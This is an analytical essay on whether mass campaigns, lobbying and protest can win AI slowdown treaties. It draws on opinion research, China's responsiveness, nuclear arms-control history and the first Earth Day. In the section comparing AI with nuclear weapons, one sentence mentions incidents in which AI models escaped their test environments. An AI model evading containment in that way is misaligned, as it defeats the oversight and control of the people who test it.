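| Lax and Phillips | 39 policies across the states | About half |
| Matsusaka (2010) | 10 high-profile issues across the states | 59% |
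| Matsusaka (2024) | 4,094 legislators' votes on 32 laws | 66% |

John Matsusaka's later study has the advantage of using real ballots instead of polls. In nine states, citizens who gather enough signatures can force a public vote on whether to keep a law, so Matsusaka could compare each legislator's vote with the result in that legislator's own district. However, laws that provoke a petition are unusual, and legislators may behave differently on laws that attract less attention. Legislators' votes may also match public opinion more often than policies do, because a popular idea that never reaches a vote isn't counted as a mismatch for any legislator.

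All these studies rely on opinion polls. Burstein, in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, argued that this makes the public look more powerful than it is, because pollsters ask mainly about issues that people already follow. Burstein instead drew a random sample of 60 policy proposals from the Congress of 1989–90 and found that the public could get what it wanted, but mainly on the few issues that caught its attention.

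Most proposals in the sample attracted very little activity of any kind, so the sample did not show lobbyists running everything else. Burstein concluded that politics may be more a struggle for attention than a battle between the public and organised interests. On that view, most bills die because nobody takes them up, and ControlAI is right to count speeches and articles.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why public attention changes who wins policy disputes. Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Voters rarely follow the subject, so politicians gain little by learning about it and journalists gain little by covering it. Both tend to defer to managers, who know the details and often sit on the committees that draft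 the rules. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

Executive pay is about as technical, but it makes voters angry. Managers had much less control over it, because a politician could win votes by opposing them. Culpepper argues that expertise and access lose much of their value when many people are watching. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had made a similar argument half a century earlier.

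A vote on whether to prohibit superintelligence would attract wide public attention, and campaigners could make voting no politically risky. If the ban passed, officials would then have to decide which systems it covers, how much computing power triggers an inspection and who carries out the inspections. Few voters would follow these decisions, while the companies would send their best engineers to the meetings. A movement that moves on after the vote could therefore win a ban that loses most of its effect when officials work out the details. This is a strong argument for combining mass pressure with the inside strategy.

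Politicians suffer politically when they ignore a highly salient issue. But the public may not get its way, since both parties may take up the issue and end up deadlocked.

### Why demand can fall after a victory

A campaign that succeeds may also shrink its own support. Christopher Wlezien, one of the critics of Gilens and Page, proposed in 1995 that the public acts like a thermostat. People turn up the heat when a room is too cold and stop when it is warm enough:

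*R* = *P\** − *P*

*P\** is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they think they have, and *R* is their demand for more. Suppose the public wants AI regulation at 60 on a scale of 100 and thinks it is now at 20, so demand for more is 40. If a new law raises the perceived level to 50, demand falls to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

American opinion on defence spending is the usual example. In 1980, more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defence. By 1982, after a sharp increase under President Reagan, fewer than a third said so. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien extended this work to Britain and Canada. They expected the public to react more strongly to policy on salient issues, because people can't adjust their demands to policy changes they haven't noticed.

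The model supports ControlAI's fear of half-measures. Polls would probably show a drop in demand after a well-publicised law on chatbots and children, and legislators could conclude that the public was satisfied. People respond to the policy they think they have, so a weak law with a dramatic name might reduce demand more than a strong one that nobody hears about.

The thermostat can also help campaigners. If AI becomes more dangerous, people may want more regulation, and a law that satisfied them one year may seem too weak the next. A movement that has kept its members can then ask for a stronger one. Accepting a modest law is therefore less risky if AI keeps alarming the public, but campaigners who expect to have only a year or two can't count on a chance to strengthen it.

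### What rain reveals about protest

The effects of protest are hard to measure because the biggest marches usually happen where people already agree with the marchers. If a district has a large rally and its representative later votes the way the protesters wanted, existing local opinion may explain both.

Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott found a way around this in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the US on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, which made those rallies smaller for reasons unrelated to local politics. The economists compared counties that had the same chance of rain but different weather on the day.

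Counties with dry weather had larger rallies and, later, a stronger local movement. Their residents became more supportive of Tea Party positions and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Representatives of districts with larger rallies voted more conservatively in Congress. Veuger estimated that the rallies gained Republicans three to six million additional votes for the House of Representatives nationally, several times the number of people who had attended.

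The method assumes that rain on that day affected politics only through the rallies. The economists checked this by looking at rain on other days, which did not have the same effects. However, rain falls over whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties give less independent evidence than they appear to. The exact number of votes is therefore uncertain, but the study is much better evidence than a correlation between protests and votes.

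The results fit PauseAI's belief that an early march is useful mainly for what its participants do afterwards. But the Tea Party had advantages that PauseAI lacks. It could work through the Republican Party, an election was nineteen months away, and conservative media promoted the rallies. AI protesters have supporters in both parties and no obvious candidate to vote for. The Tea Party rallies were also peaceful, and violent protest can have very different effects.

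Stefaan Walgrave and Ruud Wouters showed 269 Belgian politicians invented television reports about a demonstration, varying the protesters' numbers, unity, worthiness and commitment, the four qualities on Charles Tilly's list. Politicians who saw larger and more united crowds moved closest to the protesters' position and were most willing to act. Worthiness and commitment mattered less. The experiment measured intentions rather than votes, but it suggests that the split between PauseAI and PauseAI US could hurt the movement more than a few badly behaved marchers would.

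### Emails, calls and meetings

Researchers can test the effect of letters to legislators more directly, because a campaign can choose at random who receives them. Daniel Bergan did this in New Hampshire in 2006 with groups that wanted to ban smoking in restaurants and bars. Their supporters emailed some legislators but not others. In a study published in 2009, Bergan estimated that the emails raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points.

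Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar trial with phone calls in Michigan, where the legislature was considering a bill against bullying in schools. They randomly chose which of the state's 148 legislators would receive calls from constituents, and the calls raised the chance of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points.

These are big effects for such small actions, though both trials were too small to give precise estimates. They also took place in state legislatures, where a few messages stand out. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,300 people, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000 and has staff to sort the mail. Smoking and bullying are also easier subjects than a limit on the country's most valuable companies. At its higher budget, ControlAI expects about 90 messages per congressional seat for each request. The state trials suggest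 that this many messages could matter in a legislature where nobody else writes about AI, but they don't show that the same would be true in Congress.

Messages can work by telling politicians something they don't know. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 New Mexicans about a proposal from the state's governor, and sent half of the legislators in one chamber the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Politicians often lack this information. When David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of American state politicians, most believed their constituents were considerably more conservative than they actually were.

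A district poll on superintelligence might therefore influence legislators more than another thousand form emails, especially if they wrongly assume that voters want faster AI development. A poll costs little, and legislators know that the respondents live in the district. But it could backfire if it shows that local people care much more about other things.

Constituents have a harder time meeting senior officials if they aren't identified as donors. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that requested meetings with 191 members of Congress. Some requests said that local campaign donors would attend, and others described the same people only as constituents. The offices made senior officials available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

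Briefings don't always work, either. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Michael Camp, Cara Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer report that four field experiments in two state legislatures found no clear effect of lobbying on legislators' support. ControlAI's high success rate with British lawmakers is hard to interpret because its campaign had no comparison group, and lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI may already be more sympathetic.

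### How domestic opinion can help or block a treaty

Leaders negotiating a treaty bargain with each other and also with the legislators, voters, companies and officials at home whose support the deal needs. Robert Putnam, a political scientist, described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A country's win-set is the range of deals that its domestic players would accept, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

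Suppose the US and China are negotiating the length of a pause. These invented figures show how American opinion could change the result:

| American win-set | Chinese win-set | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 24 months | 12 to 36 months | 12 to 24 months |
| 30 to 60 months | 12 to 36 months | 30 to 36 months |
| At least 48 months | 12 to 36 months | None |

In the second row, a stronger American movement gets a longer pause. The president can truthfully tell China that Congress would reject anything shorter, and China accepts because it prefers a long pause to none. In the third row, the movement demands so much that it destroys the agreement. A campaign trying for the second outcome could cause the third if it treats every compromise as a betrayal.

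A mass campaign can also make the win-set larger. Domestic players accept a more demanding deal when they think having no deal would be worse. If voters believed that an unrestricted race would probably kill them, they would tolerate foreign inspectors and slower economic growth that they would otherwise reject. This is the best argument for ControlAI's insistence on talking about extinction.

Fear of China makes a treaty harder to reach. It convinces some Americans that a pause on unequal terms would be worse than a race, and leads them to demand stricter inspections than China's military would allow. So public concern about AI helps a treaty only if people worry more about the technology than about the other country having it.

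Putnam also explained why a willing president may not be enough. A leader can sign a deal in good faith and then fail to get it approved at home, which he called involuntary defection. Woodrow Wilson helped write the Treaty of Versailles, but in March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the two thirds it needed. China would have good reason to ask whether an American president could keep a promise to pause, and visible support from voters in many states would make that promise more believable.

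The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so it matters where a treaty's supporters live. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the seventeen least populous states, with about 7% of Americans, elect that many. Advertising aimed at the largest possible audience would mostly reach people in other states. A president can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, as presidents do for most international deals, but a later president can usually withdraw from one just as easily.

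Foreign pressure sometimes helps one side of a domestic argument. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the US agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that some officials in each country already wanted these policies but could not have won without the international deal. Something similar could happen with AI if cautious officials in Washington and Beijing each used the other country's offer to defeat colleagues who wanted to race.

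### How far China's government responds to its public

Chinese officials respond to some public pressure even though the country has no competitive national elections. In a study published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request. The response rate rose by eight to ten percentage points when the writer hinted at collective action or threatened to complain to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal Communist Party member made no clear difference.

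These officials were answering a request for information, which required almost nothing of them. They also had a personal reason to respond, because unrest in their county can damage their careers. National leaders deciding whether to give up an advantage in AI face a very different choice.

Tianguang Meng, Pan and Ping Yang surveyed 1,377 more senior officials, provincial and city leaders, who said they were willing to take account of public suggestions, including those posted online. The leaders were less willing to use online opinion when the survey described tension between citizens and the government. The two experiments suggest that a threat of protest can get a local official to answer, but open hostility makes leaders less inclined to let the public influence policy.

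The Chinese government also limits how far public concern can turn into organised action. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts examined millions of Chinese social media posts, and later tested the censors by writing their own. Censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts about events that could bring people into the streets, even when the posts supported the government. So Chinese users may be able to say that AI is dangerous, and even that officials are handling it badly, but the government would probably soon shut down a Chinese group like PauseAI if it called national marches.

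Protests in China sometimes get results. In 2007, thousands of people marched in Xiamen against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to another city, where it later suffered explosions. The protesters had a clear local demand, and the government could meet it without giving up the plant. The government could not meet a demand for a pause in AI development the same way, since moving a data centre to another province would not slow the technology.

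A larger case is the end of China's strict Covid controls. Protests spread across several cities in late November 2022, and the government dropped most of the controls on 7 December. Public anger probably affected the timing, but the authorities were already unable to contain the virus, the economy was suffering, and officials had begun to relax the rules earlier in November. Lockdowns also differ from a future extinction because hundreds of millions of people had experienced them.

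Public feeling can matter in Chinese diplomacy too, though the government has much control over when people express it. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss compared anti-foreign protests and found that Beijing sometimes allows protests in order to convince other countries that it can't back down. It allowed them after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, when it wanted more room to negotiate. In Putnam's terms, Beijing can make its win-set look smaller when that helps it bargain.

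Chinese leaders who had already decided to seek a pause might let citizens voice their fears about AI, and could cite those fears to ask for better terms. Leaders who wanted to keep racing could delete posts expressing the same fears. Campaigners outside China therefore have a better chance of influencing Beijing through its scientists, officials and security advisers than by reaching hundreds of millions of Chinese viewers. These insiders can tell the leadership that an uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone, including the Party, without appearing to organise against it.

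## Nuclear weapons: protest, film and arms treaties

Campaigners who want an AI treaty cite nuclear arms control more than any other precedent. Team Human says that countries limited nuclear weapons with the backing of ordinary people. An article from the University of Notre Dame (2025) makes the stronger claim that progress on limiting these weapons has usually come from social protest and organised advocacy. This claim is partly true of the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but hardly true of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

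### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Over the next few years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in American children's baby teeth. Parents with no interest in military strategy now had a reason to oppose testing, and they could do so through new groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE).

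President Eisenhower was open to arms control but had his own proposals and did not want to start with testing. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concludes that protest in the US and abroad forced his administration to make a test ban its priority. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the US soon followed.

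Protesters had much less influence over the terms of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Many of them wanted to end all tests, but underground explosions were hard to detect from abroad. The US wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. The two governments therefore banned all tests except underground ones.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the treaty was also a way of managing Germany. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, which would be much harder to develop without testing in the atmosphere. The treaty rested on an unwritten bargain that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. Fallout was the reason the superpowers were discussing tests. Germany and the fright of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis help explain why they agreed when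 they did.

Public support mattered again when the treaty reached the Senate. Early letters to Congress were heavily against it, so President Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it, with help from SANE's co-founder Norman Cousins. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had reassured sceptics that the ban might increase America's nuclear lead, because the US was better at testing underground.

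The treaty removed most of the fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did not slow the arms race, and the US carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The mass movement faded once the harm that had alarmed parents was largely gone.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

McNamara also worried that more countries would get the bomb. He listed West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel as candidates. China tested a weapon in October 1964, which showed that even a very poor country could build one. According to Cameron, American officials feared that a regional nuclear war could draw in the superpowers, and that countries with their own bombs would be harder to influence. Soviet leaders had similar fears.

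The main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the role of America's allies. The US had planned a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several countries, partly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence, and the Soviet Union objected. Both sides gave way in late 1966. The US quietly dropped the fleet plan and gave West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO planning group instead. The Soviet Union stopped asking for wording that would have prevented the US from training allies to deliver American weapons. The treaty was ready for signature in 1968.

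Protest had little to do with any of this. The governments of smaller countries did more, such as Ireland's, which had begun pressing for a treaty at the United Nations in 1958. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, however, summarises the historian Lawrence Wittner's argument that public opinion was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or renounce nuclear weapons. Public opinion did matter in some countries. In Sweden, opposition from the governing party's women's organisation helped turn the country away from building a bomb. But giving up a national weapons programme is different from negotiating a global treaty.

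The treaty is therefore weak evidence that a mass campaign on AI would work, but much better evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate against a danger they both recognise. Four countries on McNamara's list never built a bomb, though the treaty was only one reason.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward model for an AI slowdown. Most members had no nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and promised only to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. Team Human proposes a watchdog for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That watchdog would have to inspect those leading AI development, but the treaty makes inspections compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons.

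### The Freeze campaign

The movement that most resembles today's AI campaigns began with a speech in December 1979. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told a meeting of peace activists that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the US and the Soviet Union to stop producing nuclear weapons. The activists had been asking only the US to stop. Her proposal of April 1980 called on both countries to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Team Human's demand that the US and China slow down together follows the same reasoning.

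Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the freeze campaign's plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then the general public, and only then bring the issue into elections. It put its headquarters in St Louis, far from the usual centres of the peace movement, to look respectable to people who distrusted activists.

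Supporters in western Massachusetts acted earlier than planned and put a nuclear freeze to voters in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it also won in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. The movement then grew, partly because Reagan's administration began a huge military build-up and some of its officials talked as if the US could fight and win a nuclear war.

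On 12 June 1982, a crowd that Wittner puts at nearly a million marched in New York. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Outrider's *Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that 18 million Americans voted and 60% of them, or about 10.8 million, supported a freeze. AI campaigns have similar support in polls but far less participation.

| Measure | Nuclear freeze | AI campaigns |
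|---|---|---|
| Support in polls | 72%, average of five polls in 1983 | 68% for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, in a poll Team Human cites |
| Petition | 2.3 million signatures | 340,000 for the Pro-Human AI Declaration by September 2026 |
| Large march | Nearly a million, June 1982 | About 1,000 at PauseAI's rally, November 2026 |
| Votes in referendums | About 10.8 million | No comparable vote |

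Even the New York march involved only about 0.4% of Americans, far below the 3.5% that activists often cite. It still worried the White House. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's future national security adviser, organised officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to oppose the freeze in public. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes McFarlane's instructions that everyone in the room, and all their deputies, make at least four appearances within thirty days. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI's findings contradicted this.

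Reagan also began to sound more like his opponents. In April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that he was with the people protesting against nuclear war. Maar found White House memos from that spring in which aides discussed how to take over the movement's language. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. The plan offered frightened voters another way to feel safe, and Maar thinks it took away much of the Freeze's momentum.

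The freeze campaign never won the law it wanted. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but Maar argues that politicians had used the movement's popularity to get elected and then weakened the text. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states, and the movement dwindled over the next few years. The freeze had 72% support but did not decide the election. Similarly, most Americans who expect AI to cause extinction still rank other issues higher.

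Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles, a new long-range model with ten warheads each, but Congress funded only 50. Senators also made their support for those 50 conditional on serious arms talks. This was an achievement for a movement that had lost its main vote, and it depended on legislators who controlled a budget.

### The path to the 1987 treaty

Protest in Western Europe focused on NATO's 1979 plan to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles there from 1983 unless talks removed the need for them. NATO was responding to the Soviet deployment of SS-20s, which could hit European cities. Millions of Europeans demonstrated against the plan.

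In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Officials disagree about whether they meant this "zero option" seriously. Thomas Graham, an arms control official at the time, said it was meant to make the talks fail, because the Soviet Union would never give up about 1,100 missiles in return for missiles the US had not yet built. Even the officials who denied this said European protest was a reason for the offer. One of them told a leading activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

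The Soviet Union refused, as expected. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London and The Hague in October 1983, but the first American missiles arrived the following month. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. At the end of 1983, the European movement appeared to have failed.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in March 1985. He met Western peace activists often and took up several of their proposals. For a time he insisted that any deal on these missiles also restrict Reagan's missile defence plan. In February 1987 he dropped that condition and told the Soviet leadership that doing so would answer "the state of public opinion around the world".

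The US now had to decide whether to accept its own offer. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, thought backing out after so many years would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher later admitted she had gone along with the zero option hoping the Soviets would never accept it. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases to verify compliance. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

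The zero option suggests that an insincere promise can still be useful to a movement. A government makes an offer to calm the public, repeats it for years, and then finds it embarrassing to refuse when the other side accepts. Team Human points out that the heads of all four leading AI companies now publicly call for a slowdown. Some may do so because they expect rivals or governments to prevent one. Campaigners should record these statements and look for someone who can accept the offer.

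### Who deserves the credit

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, said in 1992 that the administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and won by being strong. There is a good argument for this view. The Soviet Union rejected the zero option in 1981, when the US had no intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and accepted it in 1987, when it had hundreds to trade away. If the marchers had stopped the deployment, Moscow might have kept its SS-20s.

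But the missiles were already arriving in 1983, and the Soviets responded by refusing to negotiate for more than a year. Their position changed after Gorbachev took over. He and several of his advisers denied that American military power had frightened them into a deal. They had a reason to deny it, since leaders don't like to admit giving in, but the timing supports them.

Other historians credit Reagan. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson portray him as having long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar objects that this leaves out domestic politics, including evidence from the administration's own records that it took the Freeze seriously. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because a peace movement could more easily influence a president who privately dreaded nuclear war. Knopf thinks the Freeze may have helped bring out that dread in Reagan.

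There is also a case for the inside strategy. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* argues that a community of American experts was key to creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. Protesters could demand talks, but someone had to work out which agreements would make war less likely and explain them to both sides.

Wittner thinks the movement mattered most. He interviewed many of Reagan's officials, and their accounts leave little doubt that protest affected what they said and offered. He is less convincing when he treats the later cuts as the movement's victory. The INF Treaty came five years after the New York march, when the Freeze had lost most of its force, and the end of the Cold War had many other causes. He also notes that governments have been most active on arms control when the movement was strongest, but a dangerous period such as the early 1980s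 could produce both marches and negotiations even if neither caused the other.

Specialists who broadly agree with Wittner still think he overstates his case. At the Wilson Center event, the historian David Patterson described the movement as one of several important influences on fairly pragmatic leaders. Stan Riveles, a former arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues responded to activists every day. But they had plenty of freedom to act and tried to change public opinion themselves.

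Knopf, who joined the protests as a student, gives the most useful answer because he separates the stages of a negotiation. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he used statistical tests and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. There were only a limited number of such decisions during the Cold War, so the statistical result needs the support of his case studies.

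His work suggests that protest has most influence at the beginning and end of arms negotiations. It can force a government to start talking, as the Freeze did, or make one proposal the top priority, as the fallout protests did. Once serious negotiations begin, protesters have little effect on the details. They can help again when a legislature has to approve the agreement.

Knopf describes several routes by which activism can change what a government wants:

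- **Political pressure:** voters make it costly for leaders to do nothing.
- **Allies inside government:** activists work with legislators, or strengthen officials who already favour an agreement.
- **Information and ideas:** groups supply analysis or a proposal that officials find persuasive.
- **Moral norms:** campaigners make a weapon seem unacceptable, as they did with landmines.
- **Learning:** protest makes leaders spend time on a danger they would rather not think about.

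Knopf offers the last of these as speculation. If the speculation is right, a campaign about AI could be useful even if it never won a vote, because officials preparing for questions about superintelligence would have to learn something about it. What they learned might also make them want superintelligence more, as critics of lobbying fear.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Farmers, students and doctors go about their lives until the missiles land, and most of the main characters are dead or dying by the end. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience at about 100 million, which would be more than two in five Americans.

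In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), the AI campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin say the world needs "a Day After for AI" and hope that the documentary *The AI Doc* will be one. They credit *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war, with giving shape to a mass movement and helping Reagan see the human stakes of his decisions, and they connect it to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

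The dates don't fit this story well. The New York march took place 17 months before the broadcast, and the movement was shrinking soon after the broadcast. Reagan had already proposed the zero option in 1981 and said in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war.

Reagan watched the film at Camp David six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the US must do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Raskin leaves out the deterrent when he paraphrases the entry. But deterrence was already Reagan's policy, and the first Pershing missiles arrived in West Germany three days after the broadcast.

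Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 18 November gives the legend even less support. He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and present it as proof that its policies were right. Shultz did this when ABC interviewed him immediately after the film. Also on 18 November, Reagan received a military briefing on the plan for a nuclear attack, which he found "most sobering".

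Reagan became more conciliatory, and in January 1984 he gave a speech about the common interest of the United States and the Soviet Union in avoiding war. The film may have contributed, but so may the briefing, the European marches, the coming election and a NATO exercise in November 1983 that Soviet forces nearly mistook for preparations for an attack. Nobody can separate the film's effect from the effects of the others.

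Researchers knew the date of the broadcast in advance, so they could study the public more carefully. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran nationwide telephone surveys that evening, before and after the film. Views about nuclear war and defence changed little. The one surprise was that Reagan gained support, apparently because some viewers rallied round him.

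Surveys on the same night can miss effects that take time or spread through conversation. In a study published in 1985, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned the same people before and after the broadcast. They looked for effects of discussion and news coverage as well as of watching, and found that some attitudes changed. The changes were modest, far smaller than the shift in public opinion that peace groups had hoped for and conservatives had feared.

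Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, also followed up with people they had interviewed two weeks before the film. Nuclear war had become a more salient issue for them, and they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activity. But they felt less able to make a difference and had less desire to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes appeared even among people who had not watched, so the weeks of publicity probably had an effect of their own. The study can't show how much the film itself did, because it had no group that the controversy hadn't reached.

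These studies mostly measured different things. Support for a freeze was already above 70%, so the film had few people left to convert, but worry had more room to grow. For an AI campaign, the loss of confidence matters more than the lack of conversions, because fatalism keeps worried people from taking part. The Freeze groups had recognised this danger and organised viewing parties, local telephone lines and public meetings to give viewers something to do next.

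The film's modest effect on opinion is more striking given its reach. A hundred million people watched for about two hours, which comes to 12 billion viewer minutes, or more than ten minutes each for a billion people. ABC spent about $7 million on the film, so each dollar bought roughly 1,700 minutes. No AI safety channel comes close to that, and because audiences are now more divided, it would be much harder to get so many people to watch the same broadcast on one evening.

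Another 1983 film, *WarGames*, has a better claim to have changed policy. In it, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Common Dreams recounts that Reagan saw the film and asked his top military adviser whether something like that could really happen. The adviser replied that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security. A billion viewers would have added little, because the film led one powerful viewer to ask a specific question, and the government could act on the answer without negotiating with anybody.

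### What AI shares with nuclear weapons

AI resembles nuclear weapons in some of the ways that made treaties possible, but not in others:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | Two destroyed cities, sick fishermen, fallout in milk and teeth | Hacking, scams and lost jobs, but no example of the worst outcome |
| Producers | A few governments | A few companies, mostly in the US and China |
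| Counting | Satellites and inspectors can count missiles | Inspectors could count chips, but people can copy software |
| Commercial demand | Almost none for warheads, though nuclear reactors also sell electricity | Consumers, businesses and investors all want more |

Fallout was useful to campaigners because it was both harmful in itself and a sign of a worse danger. AI's nearest equivalents are probably the incidents in which models have escaped their test environments. But campaigning on a visible harm can lead governments to fix only that harm. When they moved nuclear tests underground, milk became safer but the arms race continued. Laws on chatbots or data centres could likewise reduce AI's visible harms without addressing its greater dangers.

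The worst outcome is also harder to show for AI than for nuclear weapons. Daniel Kwan, a producer of *The AI Doc*, says nuclear weapons have one basic worst case that a film can show, while AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies". Filmmakers also have to explain how people lose control of AI before a story about it can frighten anyone.

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in having few producers. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, and they depend on specialised chips from even fewer suppliers. Two governments could therefore restrain most of the leading developers, at least for now. But these developers are private companies that can lobby, sue and move staff abroad, whereas the laboratories that designed warheads worked for the state.

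Counting chips would be easier at the start than later. Large data centres use enormous amounts of power and are difficult to hide, which would help with the chip tracking that Team Human wants. However, an inspector who finds 100,000 chips would still have to find out whether they are running a customer service program or training a dangerous model. Unlike missiles in silos, chips can also become more capable after they are counted, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with them. A limit that is safe one year may therefore be too loose the next. Destroying a missile removes the threat, but deleting a model may not, because the company may still have a copy.

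Forsberg could also argue for the Freeze on the grounds that stopping immediately would leave the two sides about even. A freeze on AI would preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse and some Americans a reason to think they can win instead. By 1963, Kennedy had concluded that even a surprise attack could not protect the US from devastating retaliation, so a nuclear lead was worth less than it seemed. Many people in Washington and Beijing still believe that a lead in AI is worth a great deal.

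The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is commercial demand. Arms manufacturers wanted contracts, but households did not use warheads the way they now use AI to write emails, and cancelling the MX missile did not take anything away from voters. A pause on AI would threaten the plans of some of the world's most valuable companies and the savings of people who own their shares. It would not have to take existing chatbots away from anyone, and campaigners would be wise to say so often.

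## Environmental campaigns: Earth Day, ozone and climate

Unlike nuclear warheads, pollution comes mostly from things that people want and companies sell, so environmental campaigners have met the kind of commercial resistance that AI campaigners can expect. They have also drawn some of the largest crowds in history, and one environmental group claims to mobilize a billion people every year.

### The first Earth Day

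In August 1969 Gaylord Nelson, a senator from Wisconsin, read about teach-ins where students and lecturers debated the Vietnam War on campus, and decided to hold similar ones on the environment. Denis Hayes, aged 25, ran the national office with mostly student volunteers and a budget of about $190,000 (Lewis, 1990, *The Spirit of the First Earth Day*). Some 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. This was roughly one American in ten, well above the 3.5% that activists often cite. The office had spent about one cent per participant.

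The estimate of 20 million participants is plausible. The U.S. Senate's *Gaylord Nelson Promotes the First Earth Day* lists 2,000 college campuses and 10,000 schools. If each had brought in 1,000 people, they would account for 12 million, not including the crowds in the cities. Nelson let local organisers decide what to do, and the result, according to KCRW's *The History of Earth Day*, was more than 12,000 events and 35,000 speakers, including about two thirds of Congress.

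In *The Genius of Earth Day*, the historian Adam Rome (2014) thinks this freedom gave the day its lasting influence. Thousands of organisers and speakers had to work out what they thought about pollution, and many went on to environmental careers. Rome contrasts this with Earth Day 1990, which had $3 million, focus groups and a consultant who had advertised Miller Lite beer. More than a million people came to Central Park in New York, but no second "environmental decade" followed. Congress did strengthen the Clean Air Act that November, but President Bush had already proposed this in 1989.

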